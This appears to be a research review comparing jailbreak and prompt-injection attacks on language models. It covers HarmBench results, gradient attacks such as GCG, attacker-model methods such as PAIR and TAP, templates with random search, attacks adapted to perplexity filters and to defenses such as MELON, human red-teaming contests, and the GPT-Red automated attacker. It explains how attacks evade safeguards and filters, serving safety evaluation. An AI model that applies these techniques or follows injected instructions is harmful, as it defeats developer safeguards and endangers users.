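HarmBench tests attacks on language models using a fixed procedure and a set of 510 harmful requests. Of the 400 requests that use only text, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a passage of background material, and 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts. The target model answers each prompt with up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A judge then decides whether the answer is a real attempt at the request. Faulty code counts as a success, because the test is meant to measure willingness, not skill. For the copyright requests, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

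Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use one language model to attack another. In PAIR, the attacking model writes a prompt, such as a scene in which a cookery teacher explains pancakes to a class. The target replies, and a judging model scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the reply and score to revise the prompt. TAP works on several prompts at once. In each round, it writes several revisions of each remaining prompt, discards those that have strayed from the request, sends the rest to the target, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

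The table gives results for the 400 text requests. GCG needs the model's weights and a lot of memory, so it ran on only 19 open models. TAP, PAIR and the human templates also ran on two large open models and eight commercial ones, many of which are hard to attack. Including these extra models lowers the published averages for those three methods, so the last column recalculates the averages for the 19 models GCG ran on.

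| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | Published average | Average on the 19 shared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.5% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| PEZ | 1.8% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| GBDA | 1.4% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Human templates | 0.8% | 27.3% | 34.0% |
| Plain request, no attack | 0.8% | about 25% | about 29% |

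PEZ and GBDA, the two continuous relaxations, did much worse than the discrete searches. On average they succeeded no more often than sending the requests unmodified, so nearly all their successes may have been on requests that the models would have answered anyway.

The human templates also did clearly worse than GCG. They were a fixed set that other researchers had collected from the internet, and on Llama 2 they worked no better than the plain request. But HarmBench's scoring puts them at a disadvantage, because it measures the share of prompts that work and so averages over good and bad templates. If one of five templates works on every request and the other four never work, the measured rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all five succeeds every time.

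GCG's lead over TAP is small and comes mostly from one family of models. On the three Llama 2 models, GCG averaged 33% and TAP 12%. On the other models, excluding one that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG, GCG averaged 62% and TAP 58%. TAP was also weaker than it could have been, because they saved money by using Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, as the attacker.

The copyright requests lower all of these figures. On Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 90% of the plain requests, 80% of those with background material and 2% of those for copyrighted text, or 65.5% overall.

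### Old templates and new ones

Mazeika and colleagues tested the June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The human templates succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June version and 2.8% on the November version, while the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. Putting a request into a well-known template therefore made it much less likely to work on the newer model. The most natural explanation is that OpenAI had trained that model to refuse the templates in circulation.

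This did not protect the model against templates it had not seen. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) attacked the same November version with a new template and succeeded on all 50 requests. On the November version of GPT-4 Turbo, their template succeeded on 28%, compared with 2.6% for the HarmBench collection. The two studies used different requests and judges, and one good template naturally beats the average of a collection, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 2.8% and 100% on the first model.

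The new template is a human-written list of rules about how to answer, followed by the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using both intuition and measurements of how each rule affected the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure".

An old template can also keep working for years on models whose developers have not trained against it. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. One attack was AIM, a template that had been among the most popular on a jailbreak-sharing website. It succeeded on 99% of the questions with Vicuna and 100% with DeepSeek-V3, the newest model tested, but on only 13% with Llama 2 and none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly, so on that model the template again did worse than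 no attack.

GCG's results varied much less, ranging from 44% to 87% and averaging 57% on the five open models where Chu and colleagues ran it. AIM averaged 41% on the same models, but it nearly always worked on two of them and rarely or never on the other three. It would therefore rank ahead of GCG in a test on Vicuna alone, but last in a test on Llama 3 alone. GCG's 51% on Llama 3 was only 12 points above the rate for plain questions.

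### A template plus random search

Andriushchenko and colleagues combined their template with a 25-token suffix placed after the request. They improved the suffix by random search for up to 10,000 steps, scoring each version by the probability that the model's answer would begin with "Sure". The search could also run on OpenAI's commercial models because the company's interface revealed the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

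The third part, which they call self-transfer, sets the starting point of the search. They first find a suffix for a request that is easy to jailbreak, then start the search on harder requests from that suffix. Functional homotopy, the method of Wang and colleagues, also works from easy problems to hard ones, but it varies the safety of the model rather than the difficulty of the request.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded as each part was added. A request counted as a success only if GPT-4, as the judge, gave the answer the highest possible score.

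| Model | Template only | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a rewritten template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

On the two Llama models, the template scored 0% without random search. The original template also scored 0% on GPT-4o, but there adding random search helped little. The search reached 100% only after Andriushchenko and colleagues had rewritten the template for GPT-4o, which raised the success rate to 72% before any search. The search's success can therefore depend on the template, even one that fails on every request by itself, because some templates bring the model close enough to answering for a small change to succeed and others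 may not. On R2D2, the model trained against GCG, a template built around an example of a harmful answer scored 90%, compared with 8% for the standard template.

Andriushchenko and colleagues list their own 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B next to 54% for GCG, a figure from an earlier paper. But their attack used a template while GCG started from a bare request, so the difference is weak evidence about whether random search is better than gradients. They did not report results for random search without a template, or for GCG with their template. The comparison does show that a person and a simple program together can beat a more sophisticated program that works alone. Chu and colleagues later found the same ranking, with the combined attack averaging 87% over the nine models, the best of the attacks they tested.

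### Best-of-N sampling

Some attacks, such as best-of-N sampling, involve no search. The attacker makes N random variations of a request, for instance by changing capitalization or swapping characters, and sends them all to the model. A judge picks out any harmful answers. According to *Claudini* (2026), the variations in the original version are independent of each other, so the attacker can't use one attempt to improve the next.

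The attack relies on the effect that Chouldechova and colleagues described for repeated sampling. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 1,000 variations will work 99% of the time. But the chance differs between requests. If it is 0.5% for half of the requests and zero for the rest, the overall success rate levels off at 50%, however many variations are tried.

Repetition also helps attacks that are not designed around it. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a method in which a language model rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 46% of requests in one run and 92% in ten runs. If every request had a 46% chance on each run, ten runs would succeed 99.8% of the time, so some requests must have been much harder than others. HarmBench tested a version of this method that scored 2.7% on the same model. That version used a weaker model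 to rewrite requests, and its score was an average over five persuasion techniques rather than the result of the best one.

### GCG and PAIR under a fluency filter

GCG's suffixes look like noise, so a company could block them with a filter that rejects unnatural text. Attacks written by people or other models read as ordinary language, which is one of the main arguments for using them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested how much this advantage matters when the attacker knows about the filter.

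Their filter counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens from websites, books, code and other sources. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

with 1 added to each pair's count so that no pair has a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

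(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If six of the pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has 1 in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276, a limit that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. This is very lenient, because a model that treated all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would give every text a perplexity of 32,000.

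Even so, the filter reduced the success of ordinary GCG and of the template with random search to nearly zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to the filter. They restricted GCG to replacement tokens that would pass the filter and random search to the 100,000 most common pairs, and they had PAIR discard any prompt that the filter would reject. The table gives average success rates on ten open models for 300 HarmBench requests, excluding those about copyright.

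| Attack | No filter | Filter, with the attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (readable suffixes built by beam search) | 10% | 10% |

GCG lost only four points when adapted to the filter, and it still beat PAIR on nine of the ten models. This is direct evidence against the idea that natural-sounding attacks are stronger. The comparison also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, and random search had the highest success rate for a given number of operations.

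However, the ranking is weaker evidence about human attackers than it appears. The winning attack contains a template that people wrote. Programs generated all the natural-language attacks, and PAIR again relied on Mixtral 8x7B, which is far less capable than a current model or a practised person. The amount of computation was also not quite the same for every attack, because each kept its own stopping rule and some stopped before reaching the limit.

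When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter's limit until it let through only 95% of ordinary text, the template with random search had trouble getting above a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% under the lenient limit. But the stricter limit would block many more harmless messages, which a company might not accept.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

Most comparisons use the original 2023 version of GCG. *Claudini* suggests that gradient attacks can do much better than this version. It gave AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 existing attacks. The agents had to design a better algorithm, test it within a fixed amount of computation, read the results and try again, about a hundred times. They wrote programs that search for attack prompts rather than writing the prompts themselves.

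The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a given policy. The attack adds a 30-token suffix to a harmful message so that the model classifies it as safe. On 40 messages that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm was the improved GCG of Li, Guo and colleagues, which succeeded 47.5% of the time. Algorithms from two separate runs of the agents succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

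The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The attacker had to make it output one particular word. After 100 automated trials to tune its settings, the best existing algorithm succeeded in 82% of cases, while the agents' best algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases. The agents had never worked on this model and had developed those algorithms on smaller ones, using the more abstract task of finding a 15-token input that makes the model output ten randomly chosen tokens.

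The abstract task gives the cleanest ranking of optimizers because it removes templates, judges and every other aid. All methods had the same budget and attacked the same five models.

| Method | What it does | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed methods | Improve on ADC | 1.85 |
| GCG as improved by Li, Guo and colleagues | Swaps tokens, guided by corrected gradients | 3.23 |
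| GCG | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients | 4.43 |
| Relaxed projected gradient descent | Optimizes mixtures of tokens | 4.44 |
| ADC | Optimizes mixtures that gradually narrow to single tokens | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients, one position at a time | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Optimizes mixtures of tokens | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Optimizes vectors and rounds them to tokens | 11.21 |
| Random search, without its template | Swaps tokens at random | 12.33 |

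PEZ and GBDA still trail GCG by a wide margin, as they did in HarmBench. But two newer relaxations do as well as GCG, which fits the earlier results of Geisler and colleagues. The agents built their best general method on one of these relaxations, ADC.

Random search did far worse than GCG in this test, although its success rate was more than three times GCG's in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues. The difference is largely due to the template, which *Claudini* removed. The task also matters, because making "Sure" more likely is much easier than forcing ten random tokens. Best-of-N did worse still, with a loss of 15.73, but *Claudini* had replaced its judge with the loss and turned it into a step-by-step search, so the result is little evidence of how well Best-of-N works as a jailbreak.

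Automatically tuning GCG's settings with the program also lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as that of the best untuned method. When a paper reports that a new attack beats GCG on default settings, the difference may therefore be mostly due to GCG's lack of tuning.

These results are the best recent evidence for gradient-based attacks, but they do not show that the new algorithms would beat a person. *Claudini* includes no human attackers or attacks like PAIR. Its tasks also suit optimizers unusually well, because the attacker wants one exact output and so does not have to choose a target.

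### Model size, keywords and judges

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG on three open models of different sizes and concluded that larger models are harder to attack.

| Model | Success by keywords | Success according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% |

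The three models differ in many ways besides size, so size may not be why GCG failed on the larger ones. They come from three companies that trained them differently, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. Tan and colleagues also used a small budget of 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. A budget that is enough for a weakly trained model may be far too small for a well-trained one. If GCG does fail on large models because of their size, that would help explain why people do better than GCG on commercial chatbots, which are larger still.

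Comparisons within a single family do not show the same trend. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to the 7B version of Llama 2, 30.0% to the 13B version and 37.5% to the 70B version. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often on the 3B version of Llama 3.2 (24%) than on the 1B version (1%).

That 1% is for the same 1B model on which Tan and colleagues measured 39.9%. Boreiko and colleagues put safety instructions before every conversation and used different requests and a different judge. The spread is similar on Llama 3 8B, where GCG's success rate was 9% for Boreiko and colleagues, 35% for Geisler and colleagues, 51% for Chu and colleagues, and 59% for Wang and colleagues, who ran it for 1,000 steps. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between attacks, so GCG's success rate in one paper cannot be compared with a human attack's success rate in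 another.

The gap between the two columns of the table comes from scoring. The keyword method, which Zou and colleagues used, counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the answer is harmless, off-topic or meaningless. When Mazeika and colleagues tested it on random harmless paragraphs, it classified 72% of them as successful attacks. On real answers, it agreed with human labels 70% of the time, while HarmBench's judge, a version of Llama 2 13B that they had trained for the purpose, agreed 93% of the time. Tan and colleagues could not use keywords on GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely uses standard refusal phrases in its reasoning.

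Language-model judges also differ. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 answers by hand and compared several judges' verdicts with these labels. HarmBench's judge missed 18% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Llama 3 70B, using instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, missed 42% and wrongly flagged 3%. An attack that truly succeeds half the time would score 43% with the first judge and about 31% with the second. That difference would be enough to reverse the order of GCG and TAP in HarmBench if different judges scored the two attacks.

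### What decides the ranking

The attacker's access matters most, because it determines which attacks can run at all. GPT-4 Turbo's weights are secret, so Mazeika and colleagues could test GCG on it only with suffixes computed on open models. These succeeded 22% of the time, while TAP, which could adjust its prompts based on GPT-4 Turbo's replies, succeeded 36% of the time. Sometimes an interface gives the attacker so much control that no search is necessary. Anthropic let developers write the first words of the model's answer, and Andriushchenko and colleagues combined this feature with their template to reach a 100% success rate on six Claude models from 2023 and 2024. On one of the six, Claude 2.1, they needed up to 100 attempts per request, and about 20% of the successes were errors by the judge.

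When a model has a filter, the ranking of attacks depends on what the filter detects. A perplexity filter works against noisy suffixes, while a filter trained on known jailbreaks works against templates. When Chu and colleagues added PromptGuard, a classifier trained on known jailbreaks, the success rate of the template with random search fell to 0%. PAIR and TAP, which write a new prompt for every request, still succeeded more than 15% of the time against eight defenses running together. The 0% probably overstates the protection, since the perplexity filter also seemed to stop GCG and random search until Boreiko and colleagues adapted those attacks.

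On an open model without a filter, which attack works better depends mostly on the template's age and the attacker's computing budget. GCG needs about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to attack one request on a 7B model, while a template can be reused without further computation. On a model like Vicuna, whose developers never trained it against popular templates, GCG is slower and less successful than the AIM template. On Llama 2 or Llama 3, the old templates are useless, and GCG beats them easily. A new template tested on the target model, with a search added where needed, did better than GCG alone in every comparison here that included both.

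## Red-teaming contests: people against automated attacks

The human attacks in the benchmarks were all prewritten templates, some of them years old. A live attacker, unlike a template, can read the model's reply and try something else. Developers hire people to attack their models this way before release, a practice known as red-teaming. Researchers have also tested human red-teamers and automated attacks on the same systems.

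### Hired red-teamers and six automated attacks

In 2024, Li and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in ordinary conversation, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Two people could independently try each request, and a third could start again if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful. The team also ran six automated attacks on three of the models, using the attacks' default settings.

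| Defense | People | GCG | PAIR | At least one of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' test) | 0% (developers' test) | not tested |

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal values during training, and DERTA teaches the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. CYGNET is a commercial model that uses circuit breakers. Li and colleagues summarize their result as a success rate above 70% for people against defenses that hold automated attacks to single-digit rates. That summary fits latent adversarial training and CYGNET well, but people succeeded only near 50% of the time against the open circuit-breaker model, and DERTA was also weak against automated attacks.

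The table is the most direct comparison of live people with GCG, but it somewhat overstates the people's advantage. They could change their approach for each defense, while GCG ran as published. Geisler and colleagues later got much better results from GCG against circuit breakers by changing its target, so some of the gap in the first row comes from the fixed opening that GCG originally targeted. Li and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a one-to-one comparison. People also cost far more, and they had a time limit, while the programs had a limit on steps.

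People also did better than automated attacks against a model that the team had trained to forget hazardous biology. They recovered the missing knowledge on 11 more of the 43 questions (25.6 percentage points) than all six automated attacks combined. But this took 240 hours of work, and the testers had no training in the subject.

### Turns and feedback

The red-teamers could send several messages per attack, while each automated attack was limited to one. Of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks, 92% took more than one turn, and the 537 jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each. Much safety training uses short exchanges, so the defenses may have failed because the conversations were longer.

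*M2S* (2025) tested this by rewriting multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, which worked about as well as the original conversations, and better on many models. So an attacker who already has the text doesn't need to lead the model through it one step at a time. But the original attackers could read each reply before writing the next message, and might never have found the text without that feedback.

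*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from reading its target's replies, with no people involved. A language model wrote messages meant to make another model break its developer's instructions. In one version of the test, the attacker made a number of independent attempts. In the other, it made the same number in sequence, seeing each result before writing the next message. The attacker succeeded more often in the second version, and the advantage was larger when it had more attempts. The same model was the attacker in both versions, so neither human authorship nor skill can explain the difference.

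### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attack

An attacker can also study a defense and redesign the attack to beat it. This is called an adaptive attack in computer security. Researchers on image classifiers came to insist on testing defenses this way after variants of simple, known methods kept breaking defenses published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that language-model researchers had forgotten this lesson, and tested 12 published defenses to show it. They presented the paper at USENIX Security in 2026.

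Most of the 12 defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of them, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of four kinds:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- The reinforcement learning attack used a language model as the attacker. It proposed a text, saw the target's output and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions per request, and the training then adjusted the attacker's weights to favor whatever had scored well.
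- The search attack kept a pool of attack texts. At each step it showed some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with the target's responses and a critic model's scores, and Gemini wrote eight new versions.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The study tested both people and the search attack on eight defenses against prompt injection, and reinforcement learning on the other four. It tested GCG, which uses gradients, on only one of those four. So the study doesn't compare people with GCG or reinforcement learning on the same defense.

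The search results help to separate the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of having a person write it. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar reads a document that contains planted instructions. AgentDojo supplies a fixed template for the planted text, while the search program could revise its text. Neither model tested had any added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 30% of the time and the search 100%. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded and the search succeeded 75% of the time.

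The search also worked better when the attacking model was given details of the defense. MELON, one of the 12 defenses, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the planted text as the cause. Without this information, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues included a description of MELON in what they gave the attacking model, it soon wrote instructions that applied only if the assistant was not summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

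### The 29 shared scenarios

In the contest, each participant wrote a text for the assistant to find, watched its reasoning and actions, and then revised the text. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. Twenty-nine combinations of model, defense and task appeared in both the contest and the search experiments. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries.

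The 100% figure is for all participants counted as a single attacker, so it benefits from repeated attempts, as best-of-N sampling does. Nasr and colleagues say that usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, whereas the search ran only once. They found that its results varied a lot between runs and expected several runs to help. Extending the run would probably not have helped much, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

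To correct a similar mismatch between GCG and repeated sampling, Chouldechova and colleagues suggested testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search, so that it also gets 392 chances. The equivalent here would be to restart the search as many times as there were people.

Comparing the search with individual people is fairer, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search, which beat the other two. That gap is about two scenarios, which is too small to rank a skilled person above the search. The three also chose to attempt every scenario, so they may not be typical of the participants.

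Other differences favored the automated search. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. To score, they had to get the assistant to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, although the published comparison counts only whether the attacker's task was completed. When the defense was a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score. People still needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50.

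The contest's own success rates, which count individual submissions, are hard to interpret. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter added. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned something in between.

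### How little the contest says about gradients

The search attack uses a language model to write ordinary prose and uses no gradients, so the 29 scenarios compare people with a descendant of PAIR and TAP. GCG was tested against only one defense, RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt and uses gradients to find that text. GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%.

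That is close to a tie, yet Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks unreliable and recommend attacks that work on text directly. They say gradient attacks are slow, need a lot of compute and tuning, and have regularly lost to experts in earlier contests. Several of them have attacked models for years, and one, Nicholas Carlini, co-led the 2023 study in which text optimizers missed most of the known solutions. Their judgment deserves weight, but their evaluation of the 12 defenses did not test it. RPO was also an easy target, since the same kinds of attacks worked on models with and without it.

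Reinforcement learning succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests, compared with 51.7% for the red-teamers a year earlier, but the conditions were different. The automated attacker had up to 160 attempts per request and improved between sessions. Its score also included the probability the target model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which a person in a chat window can't see.

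### Scripts on a public challenge site

Automation had a clear advantage in another data set. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a website where visitors try to get protected chatbots to reveal secrets or break their rules. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they worked on only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used scripts for at least part of the work.

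The users chose their own methods, however, so the difference may come from the people rather than the methods. Someone who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably knows more about chatbots than the average visitor, and 41% of all users never solved anything. Mulla and colleagues also labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels to sort the rest. A visitor who gave up after five messages therefore counted against the manual method.

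Of the 347 pairings that involved scripts, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time, and purely automated ones 76.9%. That could mean manual work added nothing, or that people turned to it when their scripts failed. On some challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who used scripts. Scripts did best on tasks that required trying many variations systematically. People wrote these scripts, so the comparison is between two ways for a person to work. It doesn't involve gradient-based attacks.

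### An attacker trained by self-play

The strongest result for automation comes from OpenAI, which had described earlier automated red-teamers as often repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried to fix this by rewarding attackers for variety as well as success, in both jailbreaks and prompt injections. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues presented in July 2026, applies reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, using about as much computation in training as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

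GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against several defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, it received a task, such as getting an assistant to leak a password, and a place to put its text, such as one email. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earned a reward if the final attack worked, but nothing if it had changed anything a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks, so training against several made it find each one's weaknesses. OpenAI compares this training to how human attackers work, since both try strategies and repeat what succeeds.

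Wallace and colleagues used a public prompt-injection contest for their comparison with people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in this contest, which the UK and US government AI institutes helped to run. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the assistant do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. Only 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

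Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks in the contest's scenarios with ones written by models, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

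These figures show that a trained attacker can far outperform the typical human attack on this kind of task, but not that it outperforms the best people or all of them together. Wallace and colleagues describe the human score as an average, whereas Nasr and colleagues pooled their participants. If each human attack has a 13% chance of working, at least one of ten independent attacks would break a scenario about 75% of the time. GPT-Red could also refine an attack over many queries before submitting it. Contestants could test drafts too, but each person had limited time and could move between 13 models and 41 scenarios.

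Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also say GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns, the conditions in which Li and colleagues' red-teamers did so well.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest's scenarios fell below 4%, and none of the old human attacks still worked. But those human attacks date from 2025, and a stored attack can't adapt to a new model, so testing whether people can still break GPT-5.6 requires live attackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026, as well as a three-week bug bounty on agents already in commercial use.

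### What a refusal tells the attacker

GCG scores a suffix by one number, the loss. When the cooking chatbot refuses to give a pancake recipe, the loss shows how improbable the chosen opening of the reply was, but not why. An attacker can learn more from the text of the refusal. If the chatbot says it can't discuss anything made with batter, the attacker learns that "batter" is a problem and "pancake" may not be.

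Comments from the red-teamers in the 2024 study show them working this way. One noticed that the model with circuit breakers produced gibberish only after certain terms. This tester asked simple questions to find out which terms triggered it, then started a new conversation and agreed with the model on other names for those things. Another tester had often broken CYGNET by pretending that words meant their opposites. This hardly ever worked on the model with latent adversarial training, so the tester switched to asking for a different tone, which worked.

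Some of the testers' theories were not well founded. One tester chatted about sheep in New Zealand between attempts, hoping to distance each attempt from the last, but admitted not knowing whether it made any difference. Still, a tester can use even a doubtful theory to decide what to try next, and can change the whole premise of a prompt in one attempt, while a step of GCG changes a single token.

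Nasr and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed their search. A score that recorded only success or failure would have reduced the search to random guessing, and they did not find the probability of a given output useful either. They gave the attacking model the target's actual responses along with the critic's score. GPT-Red also learned to ask informative questions. In one exercise, it extracted a secret four-digit PIN by using a series of queries to narrow down the possibilities until only the right number remained.

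Inventing a new kind of attack is harder than refining a known one. Nasr and colleagues looked through the texts their search had produced, and every strategy they noticed was already in the literature or on the internet. An early version of GPT-Red did find an attack that was new to its developers, in which planted text imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Human researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

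## Transfer experiments: which attacks work on a second model

A red-teamer can type attacks directly into a commercial chatbot, but a GCG suffix optimized on an open model is useful there only if it transfers, meaning it also works on a model it was not made for. Transfer also gives evidence about why an attack works, since an attack that succeeds on many unrelated models must exploit something they share.

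Adversarial images often fool several image classifiers, and text jailbreaks often work on several language models. But in 2024 two research teams independently optimized images to jailbreak chat models that accept pictures, and found that they hardly ever worked on other such models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that also covers soft prompts.

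### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between changing the data a model receives and changing the model's internal representation of that data. A text attack on a language model changes the data, while a soft prompt changes the representation, because every model has its own table of embeddings.

Suppose network A converts an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies them by weights w to get its output, w · φ(x). Network B holds the same information in another form. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The output of B is then

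(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

which is the same as the output of A for every possible input. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally.

If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the output of A changes by w · δ and the output of B by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. For example, suppose A represents an input by two numbers and its output is three times the left one. B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, so its output is three times the right one. Adding 1 to the left number raises the output of A by 3 and leaves the output of B unchanged.

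To find out how much of an attack survives on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If δ can have a length of at most ε, the best attack on A points in the direction of w, so δ = εw/|w|. This changes the output of A by ε|w| and the output of B by εw · (Qw)/|w|. The share of the effect that transfers is

R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with about 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or 1.6%. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)), or 1.2%. The sign is negative half the time, in which case the attack on A makes B slightly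 safer.

Only the chance of a large effect falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm itself as falling that way. The probability that R is at least t in size is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 10% and 4,096 dimensions, this is less than one in 300 million. The average effect shrinks much more slowly, halving when the number of dimensions quadruples.

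### What the linear model leaves out

Real networks are not linear, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. Text attacks transfer perfectly between A and B because the two are constructed to compute the same function. Two real chatbots compute different functions, as when one refuses a request that the other answers. So the argument shows how a representation attack can fail even between models that behave identically, but it can't be used to predict how often text attacks will transfer between models that behave differently.

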